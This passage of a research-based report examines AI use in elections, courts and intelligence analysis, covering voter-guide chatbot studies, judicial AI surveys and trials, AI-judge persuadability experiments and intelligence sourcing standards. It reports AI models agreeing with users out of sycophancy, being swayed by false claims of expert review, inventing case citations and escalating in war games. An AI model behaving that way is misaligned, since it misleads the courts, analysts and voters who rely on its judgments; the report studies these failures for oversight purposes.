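A week later, both groups took a similar quiz without either tool and scored about the same. The chatbot therefore helped people find information but not remember more of it. Finding it may be enough for someone who fills in a ballot at home with the chatbot open. The experiment also found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted, but these estimates were too imprecise to rule out a slight bias toward one side.

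In another 2024 experiment, 2,474 voters in California and Texas used either their own preferred source or an AI voter guide built on data from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan election encyclopedia. According to Stanford's *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters*, those with the AI guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility toward the other party. They also chose candidates who matched their policy preferences more closely.

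Participants rated the guide as accurate and unbiased, but their ratings are weak evidence that it was, because most users of the biased writing assistants also thought the suggestions were balanced. The closer match between policies and candidates is better evidence, since a guide that pushed everyone toward one party would tend to weaken that match. Two other studies should add evidence. The University of Maryland's *VIOLETS* project is a randomized trial of a chatbot based on official local sources during the 2026 midterms, and the University of Chicago's *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes a study of a chatbot that discusses ballot measures.

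### What official data has and hasn't fixed

OpenAI and Anthropic have partnered with Democracy Works, a nonprofit that collects election data from the state and local offices responsible for it. Its chief executive, Luis Lozada, says in States United's *What Voters Deserve From AI* (2026) that using data from these offices reduces the risk that a chatbot will repeat information that another online source has changed, manipulated or taken out of context.

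ChatGPT and Claude now also add a link to a partner website below many election answers. But Schaul and Duncan found significant errors in both chatbots' voter guides after the companies announced the partnerships. ISD collected chatbot answers in June, so its results may not fully reflect any improvement from the partnerships.

An official data feed helps only if the chatbot uses it to answer the question. Both Democracy Works and the *Post*'s test dealt with details that depend on a voter's address, and a chatbot can get these wrong if it searches the open web instead. Warnings and referrals to official tools can also come too late. Schaul and Duncan found that they often appeared after hundreds of words of partly incorrect information.

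GPT-5.5 and Gemini were the most accurate models in ISD's test, although government sources made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's. Citing more government sources therefore isn't enough to make a chatbot accurate. Searching at all seemed to matter more, because only a third of the answers without any citations were complete. Old deadlines left on official websites can also mislead chatbots, so ISD advises election offices to remove outdated pages and test chatbots regularly. That takes staff and money, and *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that election officials need more of both to deal with AI.

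Better data can correct a wrong deadline, district or list of candidates, but it can't correct a slant in how a chatbot summarizes a ballot measure. BallotBot used California's guide, which prints arguments from supporters and opponents, but a chatbot can still favor one side when it summarizes them. Ash and colleagues measured whether BallotBot's answers helped voters. Checking whether its summaries treated both sides equally would require a separate paired test.

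## Courts: field trials, surveys and faulty orders

A court ruling binds people who never chose to use an AI system, so it matters how often judges use one and for what. In December 2025, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues emailed a survey to 502 American federal judges, picked at random from a list of 1,738, and 112 replied (*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, 2026).

### How many American judges use AI

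Of the judges who replied, 61.6% used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 22.4% used one weekly or daily. The most common were Westlaw's AI research tools (38.4%) and ChatGPT (28.6%), according to LawNext, a legal technology news site. The most common use was legal research, at 30%. Only 1.8%, or about two judges, said they used AI to make decisions, and 4.5% used it to inform decisions.

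The response rate was 22.3%, which limits what these figures can show. Northwestern University's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026) quotes Linna, who considers a random sample a good foundation for extrapolating to all federal judges. A random sample prevents researchers from picking judges who like AI, but the judges still chose whether to reply. The reported margin of error, about 9 percentage points, covers only chance variation from random sampling, so it does not account for any difference between judges who replied and those who did not.

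About 69 of the judges who replied used AI. If the 390 who did not reply used it half as often, the share for the whole sample would be 38% instead of 62%. The survey therefore can't establish that most federal judges use AI. It better supports the claim that most did not use it regularly. Regular users would be a majority of the sample only if almost 60% of the judges who did not reply used AI at least weekly, compared with 22% of those who replied. Use has probably grown since then.

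The answers also depended on the wording of the question. When the survey listed tools, 38.4% of judges said they never used any of them, but when it listed tasks, 50.9% said they did not use AI. Some judges may not count the AI features of a familiar research service. Several were unsure what their staff did with AI. One described a law clerk who wrote a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write its own. Ten of the 11 cases the tool cited were fake.

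### A trial with 1,559 judges in Pakistan

Surveys depend on what judges are willing to report, but in a randomized trial in Pakistan, researchers could read what judges typed into an AI assistant. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) describes the trial of this assistant, JudgeGPT, which the researchers built with the country's judiciary on OpenAI's GPT-4 family of models. JudgeGPT retrieves passages from 129,235 court rulings and statutes, and judges can open the ones it cites.

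The trial covered 1,559 judges in 118 courts, about half of Pakistan's trial judges. The researchers randomly gave 1,197 of them the assistant and training in how to use it, 180 the assistant and a general course on law and technology, and 182 only the general course. Judges trained to use the assistant sent about 212 prompts each, compared with 25 for those who had the assistant and the general course.

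Court records in Pakistan count cases by district, not by judge, so the researchers compared districts by how many of their judges had received the assistant and training early. In the median district, where about a fifth of judges had received them early, the courts resolved about 1,848 more cases a year, an increase of 6.3%. If that estimate is right, each trained judge resolved about 30% more cases. This is a large increase for an assistant that judges opened about one and a half times a week, so the true gain may be smaller.

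Appeals fell slightly. In the median district, the drop was less than 1% of the average of 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. Mehmood and colleagues call this result suggestive because it was no longer statistically significant after their strictest corrections.

The researchers also compared opinions judges wrote before and after the trial began. A language model rated the later opinion higher in 59% of pairs from trained judges and 42% of pairs from judges without the assistant, though this difference could be due to chance. Scores for language hostile to women or favorable to Islam did not clearly change.

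In about 60% of the prompts, judges asked for information, such as an explanation of a legal concept. In another fifth, the judge had already settled the outcome and wanted help with the text. In the remaining fifth, judges handed over substantive parts of their work, asking the assistant to assess the right decision, supply the reasoning or write an order with little input of their own. The 1,559 judges averaged 174 prompts each, so this last group comes to more than 50,000 prompts. Not all of these were requests for the decision itself, and judges could reject the answers.

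Only about two of the 112 American judges said they used AI to make decisions. Pakistani judges may delegate more because they have heavier caseloads and less support. The average judge in the trial decided 115 cases a month. But people may also use AI less cautiously than they say, and nobody has published comparable prompt logs from American courts.

### Could appeals or written opinions reveal a slight bias?

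The stable appeal rate is weak evidence against a slight bias in outcomes. Suppose a bias in JudgeGPT switched 30 of every 1,000 rulings from defendants to plaintiffs. Each case would still have one losing side, so if losing plaintiffs and losing defendants appeal equally often, the number of appeals would not change.

If people who lost because of a bias appealed at twice the usual rate, they would add about 0.6 appeals per 1,000 cases. But only a fifth of the judges in the median district had early access and training, so the district's rate would rise by about 0.1 per 1,000, which is roughly the standard error of the study's estimate. The study would have had a good chance of detecting the bias only if these people appealed more than three times as often as others. They have little reason to appeal more often, because a ruling based on a slanted selection of real cases looks like any other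 ruling against them.

Counting reversals would be more informative, but these appeals take years and the results are not yet available. Counting appeals by plaintiffs and defendants separately would also help, since a lean toward plaintiffs would lead to fewer appeals from plaintiffs and more from defendants.

The text scores measure an opinion's language and adjust for which way the judge decided, so they aren't designed to detect a change in who wins. In the comparison group, which didn't have JudgeGPT, about 55% of judges said they often used generative AI, and detection software classified 15% of the text in their opinions as AI-generated. If JudgeGPT and other chatbots share a bias, it would affect both groups, so comparing them would mostly fail to reveal it.

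The researchers assigned judges at random, so they could compare how often each side won in cases heard by judges with and without the assistant. If judges' rates have a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points, a comparison of 1,197 trained judges with 182 others could detect a shift of 3 points but would probably miss a shift of 1. However, Pakistan's lower courts do not systematically digitize their judgments, so the data needed for this comparison are hard to get.

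### Default judgments in Los Angeles

When a defendant does not respond to a lawsuit, the plaintiff can ask for a default judgment. The Superior Court of Los Angeles County receives up to 30,000 such requests a year in debt collection cases, and its staff spend about four minutes on each. Defendants respond in only 6% of these cases, so there is usually no opponent to point out a defect.

In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) re-examined 188 cases in which the court had granted a default judgment to a company that buys debts. They found that the court should have refused judgment in 4% of the cases because of major defects, such as a debt too old to sue over. It should have reduced the amount in 10%, and another 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected before judgment.

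The human review already had a consistent bias. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court rejected none, although six had major defects. Overlooking a defect always helps the plaintiff, so hurried review favors debt buyers even if no reviewer prefers them.

The researchers built an assistant on GPT-4.1 that checks a case file against seven legal requirements. It extracts relevant quotations, and software confirms that they appear in the file. The model then recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" with links to the quotations, and a person makes the final decision.

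In a test of the assistant, 66 law students each reviewed 12 cases, some with it and some without. With the assistant, they were 6.0% more accurate on the average requirement, a rise from about 88% to 94%, and 25.9% faster. They caught 17 of the 18 inflated claims, compared with 11 without it. On the most serious defects, they caught nine of 11, compared with eight without it. Most of the other gains came from fewer objections to valid claims.

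The students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they accepted some wrong recommendations on points that students without the assistant had judged correctly. These cases were few for any one requirement but occurred across the requirements. The losses from wrong recommendations were much smaller than the gains from correct ones. A bias in the assistant's mistakes would therefore carry over to the final decisions in a weakened form.

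The assistant didn't help with every defect. Both groups missed half of the six cases with a flaw in the record of who had owned the debt. Such a flaw can be a missing document, which the assistant can't link to. Six cases are too few to be sure that the assistant doesn't help with this kind of flaw.

The researchers also ran a paired test, replacing the defendants' names in 155 cases with names typical of different racial groups and of men or women. The assistant's accuracy differed by less than 0.8 percentage points between groups. This is a good result, but the test would not detect an assistant that leaned toward debt buyers in every case.

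The students had up to ten minutes per case, more than twice as long as court staff spend, and used the assistant for only one session. People might rely on it more after months of mostly correct answers. The researchers plan a year-long study with the court, which could show whether this happens.

### AI judges and better advocates

The Los Angeles assistant checks facts in a file, but other researchers have asked whether a model could weigh the two sides' arguments, as a judge does. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. They chose cases on which the judges had disagreed because competent lawyers could reasonably decide them either way.

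Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides. Twenty model set-ups then acted as judges. Each judge read the facts and one argument per side, always from two different advocates, and named a winner. The researchers assigned advocates to sides at random, so if an advocate's skill made no difference, each would win about half the time. Their measure of persuadability is

|*m*₁ − *m*₂| / 2*n*

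where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the numbers of wins for two advocates and *n* is the number of cases between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 cases, the score is (75 − 25)/200, or 0.25. The score runs from 0, when both win equally often, to 0.5, when one always wins.

Every AI judge favored the stronger advocates. Across all pairs of advocates, the stronger one won an average of about 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the judge. The strongest advocate beat the weakest between 63% and more than 90% of the time.

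A low score does not necessarily mean that a model judges independently, because a model that decides almost at random will also favor neither advocate. Suttle and Lillis therefore ran two more tests: they reversed the order of the arguments, and they gave the judge a single argument against the decision it had reached when given no arguments.

| AI judge | Average win rate of the stronger advocate | Rulings that changed with the order of the arguments | Rulings that changed after one opposing argument |
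|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 61% | 17% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, more reasoning | 60% | 18% | 11% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 70% | 26% | 93% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 59% | 58% | 82% |

GPT-5 nano had the lowest win rate for the stronger advocate in this table, but more than half of its rulings changed with the order of the arguments. It seems it could not tell strong arguments from weak ones. The larger models from OpenAI and Anthropic were harder to sway in all three tests. Newer models may do better still, but even the most stable set-up in the study changed 11% of its rulings when the arguments swapped places.

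Eight of the 20 set-ups consistently favored either the first or the second argument. This could matter in a real court, where procedure often fixes who argues first. In an appeal, the side that lost the original case usually argues first, so a preference for the first argument would consistently help appellants.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its ruling 11% of the time when it read only an opposing argument, but 55% of the time when a user made the same argument in reply to its earlier ruling. If a clerk disputes a model's first assessment, the model may therefore agree out of sycophancy. A false claim that an expert had already checked some work also swayed AI checkers.

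One fair objection is that judges are supposed to respond to good arguments, and that human judges also respond to good lawyers. Suttle and Lillis did not test human judges, but they found that advocates won slightly more often after reading the arguments from the real case, which suggests that legal content played some part. However, the AI judges' preferences only partly matched those of two law graduates. The AI judges found GPT-5.1 the most persuasive and GPT-4o the least. Both graduates also rated GPT-5.1's arguments highest, but neither rated GPT-4o's lowest. The graduates agreed with each other on only 100 of 180 pairs, so their ratings are an unreliable standard.

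If courts used such systems, the side with the better AI advocate would win more close cases. A debt buyer that files thousands of lawsuits can pay for a stronger model than most of the people it sues. Rulings could then consistently favor wealthier parties even if the AI judge treated every name and group alike.

### An irrelevant fact that swayed human judges

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) found that a model resisted an influence that human judges did not. They repeated an experiment in which 31 federal judges had decided an appeal in a war crimes case. The experiment varied whether the defendant was remorseful or openly contemptuous of the court, which was meant to be legally irrelevant, and whether an earlier ruling supported upholding or reversing the conviction.

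The human judges were more likely to uphold the conviction when the defendant was unsympathetic, and the precedent had no clear effect on them. GPT-4o, which decided each of the four versions 25 times, responded to the precedent, and the defendant's character made no significant difference. The judges and GPT-4o differed most when the precedent supported convicting a sympathetic defendant. GPT-4o upheld that conviction all 25 times, while about 40% of the judges did. Other models gave largely similar results.

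This is compatible with Suttle and Lillis's findings because the two experiments tested different influences. A model can recognize a defendant's remorse as a separate, irrelevant fact. An advocate's skill is harder to set aside because it comes mixed with legal points that the judge is supposed to consider. A model that passes one test should therefore still be given the other.

Posner and Saran suspect that GPT-4o also has a general tendency to affirm, which would favor the prosecution whenever a defendant appeals. It upheld the conviction about 76% of the time even when precedent supported reversal. In the same situation, human judges upheld it about 86% of the time and law students about 60%. The experiment used one case and 31 judges, so these percentages are rough. A defendant's remorse might also be more relevant than was assumed in the experiment, since a judge could treat it as a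 sign of intent.

None of the judges mentioned sympathy in their written reasons. They cited the statute and precedent, as an impartial judge would, so their opinions gave no sign that sympathy had influenced them. Similarly, the explanations for most of the changed loan decisions gave no sign that the applicant's religion had mattered. This is another reason not to expect text scores to reveal a slight bias in outcomes.

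### The faulty orders of 2025

The Law Reporters' *Majority of US Federal Judges Now Use Artificial Intelligence, Study Shows* notes that two judges acknowledged in 2025 that staff had used AI to help prepare orders containing mistakes. One of them, Julien Neals in New Jersey, had refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. A lawyer for the company wrote to the court that the opinion misstated the outcomes of several cases and quoted passages that did not appear in the decisions it cited. Neals withdrew the opinion in July.

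The other judge was Henry Wingate in Mississippi, who had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public schools. Lawyers for the state pointed out that the order named parties who were not in the case and misquoted the law. Wingate replaced it with a corrected version. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley released in October 2025, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual checks.

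In both cases, the losing side's lawyers noticed the errors, which they could confirm by comparing the order with its sources. Neither court's own review had stopped the mistakes.

An omission would have been harder to notice. If an AI tool had left out a case cited in the losing side's brief, that side's lawyers would probably have noticed and could have raised it on appeal. But if neither side had found the case, nothing in the order would have looked wrong.

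### Rules for judges and for machine-generated evidence

Most guidance for judges focuses on verification and responsibility. *Navigating AI in the Judiciary* (Dixon, Goddard and colleagues, 2025), a set of guidelines by five American judges and a professor, leaves the decision to the judge and calls for people to verify AI output. The July 2025 interim guidance for the US federal courts allows judges and staff to experiment with AI but cautions against delegating decisions to it. Pakistan's Supreme Court has told judges who use JudgeGPT to verify its references and preserve human oversight.

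Judges set their own rules for staff. In the survey by Jaitley and colleagues, a third of judges permitted or encouraged AI use in their chambers, 20.4% prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it and 24.1% had no official policy. Nearly half said court administrators had not offered them training.

The staff would have caught the errors in the two orders if they had followed these rules. The rules are much less effective at catching omissions. A judge could guard against those by having a clerk search for contrary authority without the AI tool before reading its answer.

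The US judiciary has made less progress on machine-generated evidence. Its proposed Rule 707 would have held such evidence to the same reliability standard as expert testimony when a party offered it without an expert witness. The proposal did not survive public comment, according to the abstract of a forthcoming article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, posted in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026). Bellin thinks existing rules handle most AI evidence but leave a gap for ordinary witnesses. For example, no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

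According to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, officials are close to shelving the wider effort. Critics worry about the burden on lawyers, and the drafters have struggled to define AI. A separate working draft, Rule 901(c), would require stronger proof that a recording is authentic once the other side has shown enough evidence that AI fabricated it.

That safeguard depends on someone suspecting the recording. In *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, Brinsa (2026) recounts a Texas case in which a person faced federal charges because an informant gave the government fabricated audiovisual material. The government later dropped the case without explanation, and the fabrication came out in open court only at the informant's sentencing. Nobody has established that AI produced the material, but nothing in the public record indicates that a forensic test caught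 it.

Neither proposal covers the research tools that judges and lawyers use, because the tools' output is not evidence. Rule 707 might also have allowed slightly biased evidence. Judges applying the expert standard often consider a method's error rate, which doesn't show which side the errors favor.

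## Intelligence analysis: official accounts and a thin experimental record

Court rulings are usually public, and the losing side has a reason to study them. Intelligence assessments are mostly secret, so the people they describe can't read them and object. Outsiders learn about AI in intelligence analysis mainly from officials' speeches and published rules.

### What the CIA has disclosed

In April 2026, Michael Ellis, the CIA's deputy director, said the agency had recently used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. According to Government Executive's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*, the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and plans to build AI "coworkers" into the software its analysts use. Ellis said these would draft key judgments, edit text and compare drafts against the standards for analysis, but would not do the analysts' thinking for them. He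 expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade.

The public accounts differ on how much people contributed to the AI report. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes it as written with no human involvement, but Government Executive's article does not. Neither article identifies the report's subject or readers, or explains how anyone checked it.

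The plan for AI coworkers may matter more than the single report. Key judgments are an assessment's main conclusions, and a busy official may read little else. An AI assistant that drafts them chooses which evidence to emphasize before the analyst starts editing.

In June, the CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, told an Amazon Web Services summit that the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach to new technology and would take "smart risks" and "course correct" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take ‘smart risks’ and ‘course correct’ as it adopts AI*). This approach works for errors the agency notices, but it may never notice a slight bias.

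Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was also using AI by 2024, according to Semafor. That year, the Alan Turing Institute published research that two British intelligence bodies had commissioned. The institute found AI valuable to analysts but warned that AI could add to the uncertainty in their assessments.

### One man behind almost 100 reports

The standards that Ellis wants AI to apply date from the years after American agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons. In October 2002, the agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons, and they believed it was making them in mobile plants. Both claims were wrong. The WMD Commission reported to the president, and its 2005 *Case Study* explains how the defector Curveball came to dominate the evidence.

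Curveball was an Iraqi chemical engineer. The foreign intelligence service that interviewed him would not give the Americans direct access. Between January 2000 and September 2001, the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) circulated almost 100 reports of his claims. Three other sources supplied one report each, so about 97% of the reports on mobile plants came from Curveball. Yet the October 2002 estimate attributed its judgment to "multiple sensitive sources".

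The three other sources were also unreliable. One later took back his claim. The DIA had warned in May 2002 that another was a fabricator, but it didn't recall his report, and analysts began using it again two months later.

DIA officials considered themselves a "conduit" and left it to analysts to judge whether Curveball was credible. The analysts could judge only whether his story was plausible. They believed it because it was detailed, technically feasible and consistent with what they already thought about Iraq.

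Satellite images contradicted Curveball's account by showing a wall across the path he said the trucks used. Some analysts speculated that Iraq had put up a temporary wall to deceive them. In 2002, an official from the service that had interviewed Curveball told a CIA division chief that he might be a fabricator. The division chief passed this on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed the agencies had other sources. Nobody told Secretary of State Colin Powell about these doubts before he presented the claims to the United Nations in February 2003. The CIA formally withdrew Curveball's reporting in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

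The commission found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysis. Analysts began with a reasonable suspicion that Iraq was hiding weapons and came to treat it as a fact that others had to disprove. This error was much larger than a subtle bias, but it went uncorrected through many reviews because each report was consistent with the others.

An AI system that linked every report to its original source could have shown officials how much depended on Curveball. But a system that only searched the circulated reports would have found almost 100 detailed, consistent accounts and missed many of the doubts, which were in operational messages and emails that analysts outside the CIA couldn't see. The system could also have retrieved the known fabricator's report without the warning about him, unless someone had linked the two.

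### What analysts must now disclose

A 2004 law required the new Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, to make someone responsible for the objectivity of finished intelligence. ODNI issued its analytic standards in 2007 and revised them in 2015 and 2023, according to *IC Analytic Standards*, a page on the agencies' public website.

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), also called Directive 203, requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources and distinguish evidence from their assumptions and judgments. They must assess plausible alternative explanations, acknowledge significant contrary information and explain whether a judgment has changed since earlier reports.

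Analysts also have to explain their uncertainty. Likelihood refers to an event, while confidence refers to the evidence and reasoning behind the judgment. An analyst can therefore judge an attack likely but have low confidence in that judgment because it depends on one untested source. The directive sets numerical ranges for likelihood terms, such as 45–55% for "roughly even chance" and 55–80% for "likely".

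ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, or Directive 206, addresses the Curveball problem more directly. Analysts should cite the most original source suitable for use. The directive also strongly encourages, but still does not require, a summary of which sources matter most to the key judgments and which really corroborate one another. An honest summary in 2002 would have shown that the judgment on mobile plants depended almost entirely on Curveball.

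Under ODNI's Directive 505, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), agencies must design their AI so that analysts can follow both earlier directives. Agencies must also tell recipients of data when AI produced or substantially influenced it, unless secrecy or operational needs prevent this. All three directives were on FAS's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, in July 2026, with no sign that ODNI had withdrawn any of them.

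Federal News Network reports that a December 2024 standard also covers how to cite AI-generated material. *Reliable and Verifiable OSINT with New Standard*, a blog post by the intelligence software vendor Babel Street, quotes an example that names the AI platform and gives the user's prompt. The example doesn't include the model version or the system prompt, so a reviewer who repeated the request a month later might get a different answer and be unable to tell why.

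### Meeting the standards in form only

A language model can probably check whether a draft contains the parts that the standards require. It is much harder to check whether those parts are right:

| What the standards ask for | What an AI summary can easily supply | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Source quality | A description copied from each report | Nobody has tested whether the source had access to the facts |
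| Corroboration | Several citations that agree | All the reports come from one person |
| Likelihood and confidence | An approved term, such as "likely" | The term doesn't match the strength of the evidence |
| Evidence kept apart from judgment | Separate sentences for each | A source's guess appears as a fact |
| Alternative explanations | Two alternatives, with reasons to doubt them | The strongest alternative is missing |
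| Contrary information | A paragraph on conflicting reports | The search missed the most important one |

People can fail in the same ways. The 2002 estimate described Curveball as "credible", which apparently meant only that his story was technically plausible. The commission pointed out that an ordinary reader would have taken the word to mean he was reliable.

Missing alternative explanations, like missing sources, are hard to notice. In a prewar CIA memo, analysts argued that years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors showed how well Iraq had hidden its mobile plants. The analysts seem never to have considered that the plants might not exist. A model trained mostly on text with the same assumption may also omit that possibility.

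The likelihood terms can also hide a slight bias. Suppose an AI system raises every estimate by 3 percentage points, and the unbiased estimates are spread evenly across the scale. Only about 18% of them would cross into the range of another term. For example, 53% would become 56%, changing "roughly even chance" to "likely". The other 82% would keep the same term, and readers would have no reason to doubt the terms that did change.

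Analysts who suspect bias or political influence can take their concerns to ODNI's analytic ombuds. Agencies must also regularly review their reports against the standards, but a reviewer who sees only the finished report may miss an omission.

### What experiments have tested

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries for automation bias in national security decisions. Participants did an identification task with advice from either a person or an AI system. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Over-reliance was greatest among people who knew a little about AI, and it leveled off among those who knew the most.

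If analysts follow the same pattern, a short introductory course could replace distrust with over-reliance. But the experiment compared people with different backgrounds and did not train anyone, so it can't show that a course would have this effect. The participants were also members of the public, and their task of identifying an object was much simpler than weighing conflicting reports over several weeks.

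*Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarizes two earlier studies of whether models recommend escalation in a crisis. In a war game by Rivera and colleagues, each of five models controlled eight countries for a simulated 14 days. All five escalated, and none de-escalated over the course of a game. Jensen and colleagues gave seven models 400 scenarios and found large differences between the models. The models were most aggressive when they played the United States or the United Kingdom, so the same model may give different advice depending on which country it represents.

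Elbaum and Panter repeated Rivera's game with Mistral-7B, a small open model, and ran each version ten times. Every action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

| Change to the model or its instructions | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| A short summary of research on escalation | About 5.9 | 8% |
| An instruction to balance goals against unintended reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
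| Much less randomness in the choice of words | 3.33 | 48% |
| An instruction to think about de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature, because users can easily control the tendency. That is encouraging when the problem is known, but the result also shows how much the person writing the instructions can change the advice. The instruction about de-escalation added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800 words and more than halved the average score. Someone who wanted more aggressive advice might find it just as easy to raise the score.

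A model with a lower score isn't necessarily less biased, either. The game did not measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that always gave in would have received a low score. The models in all three studies were also much weaker than current ones, and choosing actions in a game differs from summarizing evidence.

None of these experiments tested working analysts or gave anyone a slightly biased assistant. *Studies in Intelligence Vol. 69, No. 4* (2025), an issue of the CIA's journal, includes an article on lessons from war games in which people worked with AI. Agencies may also have run trials and kept the results secret. There is too little public evidence for even a rough estimate of how far a biased assistant would shift an analyst's judgment.

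### Could AI correct analysts' own biases?

The Iraq case also supports using AI. An AI system can read every report on a subject, trace each claim to its source and list the evidence against the prevailing view. Unlike an analyst, it has no career or past judgments to protect. William Schlickenmaier, a former CIA analyst, argues in *Software-Defined Intelligence* that agencies could become obsolete unless they change radically.

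AI could also preserve the reasoning behind intelligence reports. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* notes that finished reports usually leave out the hypotheses an analyst considered and the source biases they weighed. With AI tools, analysts could record each step, so a later reviewer could see which explanations the analysts rejected and why. In 2002, such a record might have shown a reviewer that analysts had set aside the satellite image of the wall.

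The main counter-argument is that AI can influence an analysis before there is a draft to check. A model that proposes the first hypotheses also affects which reports the analyst looks for. If every team uses the same model, they may all start with the most common interpretation. A fluent answer can also make weak reasoning seem well supported. Junior analysts could lose practice if they ask a model the questions they would once have discussed with a senior colleague.

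*AI and Expertise*, by a counterintelligence analyst who uses the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as work that decision-makers delegate because they can't observe or interpret everything themselves. When an analyst delegates part of that work to a model, the decision-maker depends on a judgment that the analyst may not have fully examined.

AI is most useful as a check when its errors differ from the analyst's. Models often adjust their conclusions to what the user wants, so an analyst who asks for evidence of hidden weapons may get a stronger case than the files support. The CIA's planned AI coworkers would also draft judgments and compare drafts against the standards. If one model did both jobs, it could miss its own bias. It would be safer for analysts to write down a first judgment and their main alternatives before they see the model's judgment, then ask a different model to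 argue against both judgments.

### Why outsiders can't audit these systems

Researchers could audit chatbots' answers on news and voting because the questions, the answers and the facts were all public. In intelligence work, all three may be secret. An outsider can test the public version of the same model, but the agency's version may have a different system prompt and search different documents, so its answers may differ.

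Later events provide some feedback, but it is often slow and ambiguous. The Iraq estimate got an unusually clear test because American forces occupied the country and searched it for the weapons. If an analyst puts the chance of an attack at 60%, one attack or one year without an attack can't show whether 57% would have been more accurate.

In the United States, an ODNI directive requires each agency to audit its AI periodically and let its own staff verify the results. Agencies must also test for unexpected changes in performance and keep a registry of their models. But they can waive some of the minimum safeguards if they report the waiver, and most of the directive doesn't apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified.

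The U.S. Code also requires ODNI to set guidelines for monitoring and auditing models. It calls for testing standards proportionate to risk, and lists machine translation and object recognition in images as common uses to cover. Testers can check a translation against an expert's version, or an object label against the picture, but a slight bias in a summary of conflicting reports is much harder to score.

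Congress can see some information that the public can't. ExecutiveGov reports that the House intelligence committee has approved a bill for 2027 that would fund wider access to the most capable AI models and expand oversight. Internal auditors could also test a system on real files that no outside researcher could use. The public can rely on those tests only if the agencies are willing to look for biases that would embarrass them.

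### Dependence on a few suppliers

Agencies also depend on companies that know more about the models than the agencies do. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to relax its restrictions on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons for the Pentagon. The Defense Department declared the company a supply chain risk, and the White House ordered all federal agencies to phase out its tools. By April, Anthropic had challenged the move in court, according to Government Executive. Ellis did not single out Anthropic, but said the CIA could not let "the whims of a single company" limit its use of AI and that the agency was looking to use several suppliers.

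The dispute was about restrictions that both sides knew about. It shows that an agency can lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to the quality of its analysis, but it is not evidence that any supplier has biased its model.

Suddenly replacing a model could shift an agency's assessments without anyone noticing. Suppose an agency has used one model for two years to summarize reports on a foreign army, then has to replace it within weeks. If the new model describes the same kind of evidence in slightly more alarming terms, the agency's assessments may become more pessimistic even though the army has done nothing new. Directive 203 requires analysts to explain a changed judgment by citing new information or different reasoning. An analyst who didn't know the software had caused the change would look for a reason in the reports and might well find one.

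Using several suppliers makes it easier to replace a model. It can also expose biases that the models don't share, but only if analysts or auditors put the same questions to more than one of them.

Congress has tried to strengthen the agencies' position. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* describes a part of the annual defense law that tells the intelligence agencies to develop template contract terms on data rights and compatibility between suppliers' systems. The agencies don't have to use these terms. Another part of the law gives intelligence agencies no authority to have models altered to favor a viewpoint, according to ETO AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6603*, an entry in a database of AI laws. This addresses bias an agency might request. To find bias a supplier has introduced, an agency may need training records and earlier model versions, which it may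 not get unless its contract provides for them.

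## What monitoring could detect a slow, slight bias

A court, a newsroom or an election office can test the AI system it uses, but outsiders can't test an intelligence agency's system. The main obstacle to testing is the number of cases needed. Suppose one side wins 50% of a court's close cases when judges work without AI and 52% when they use an assistant. To tell these rates apart reliably, the court would need about 9,800 cases in each group.

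That figure follows two common conventions. If the assistant has no effect, the test should raise a false alarm only 5% of the time (the significance level). If the 2-point shift is real, the test should detect it 80% of the time (the power). The number of cases needed in each group is then

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², and those two numbers are the bell-curve values for 5% significance and 80% power. Because the formula squares the difference, detecting a shift half as large takes about four times as many cases.

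A paired test needs fewer, because both versions of a case share the same facts. Only the pairs with different results matter. If *d* is the share of such pairs and *s* is the net shift, the number of pairs needed is about

*n* = 7.85 × *d* / *s*²

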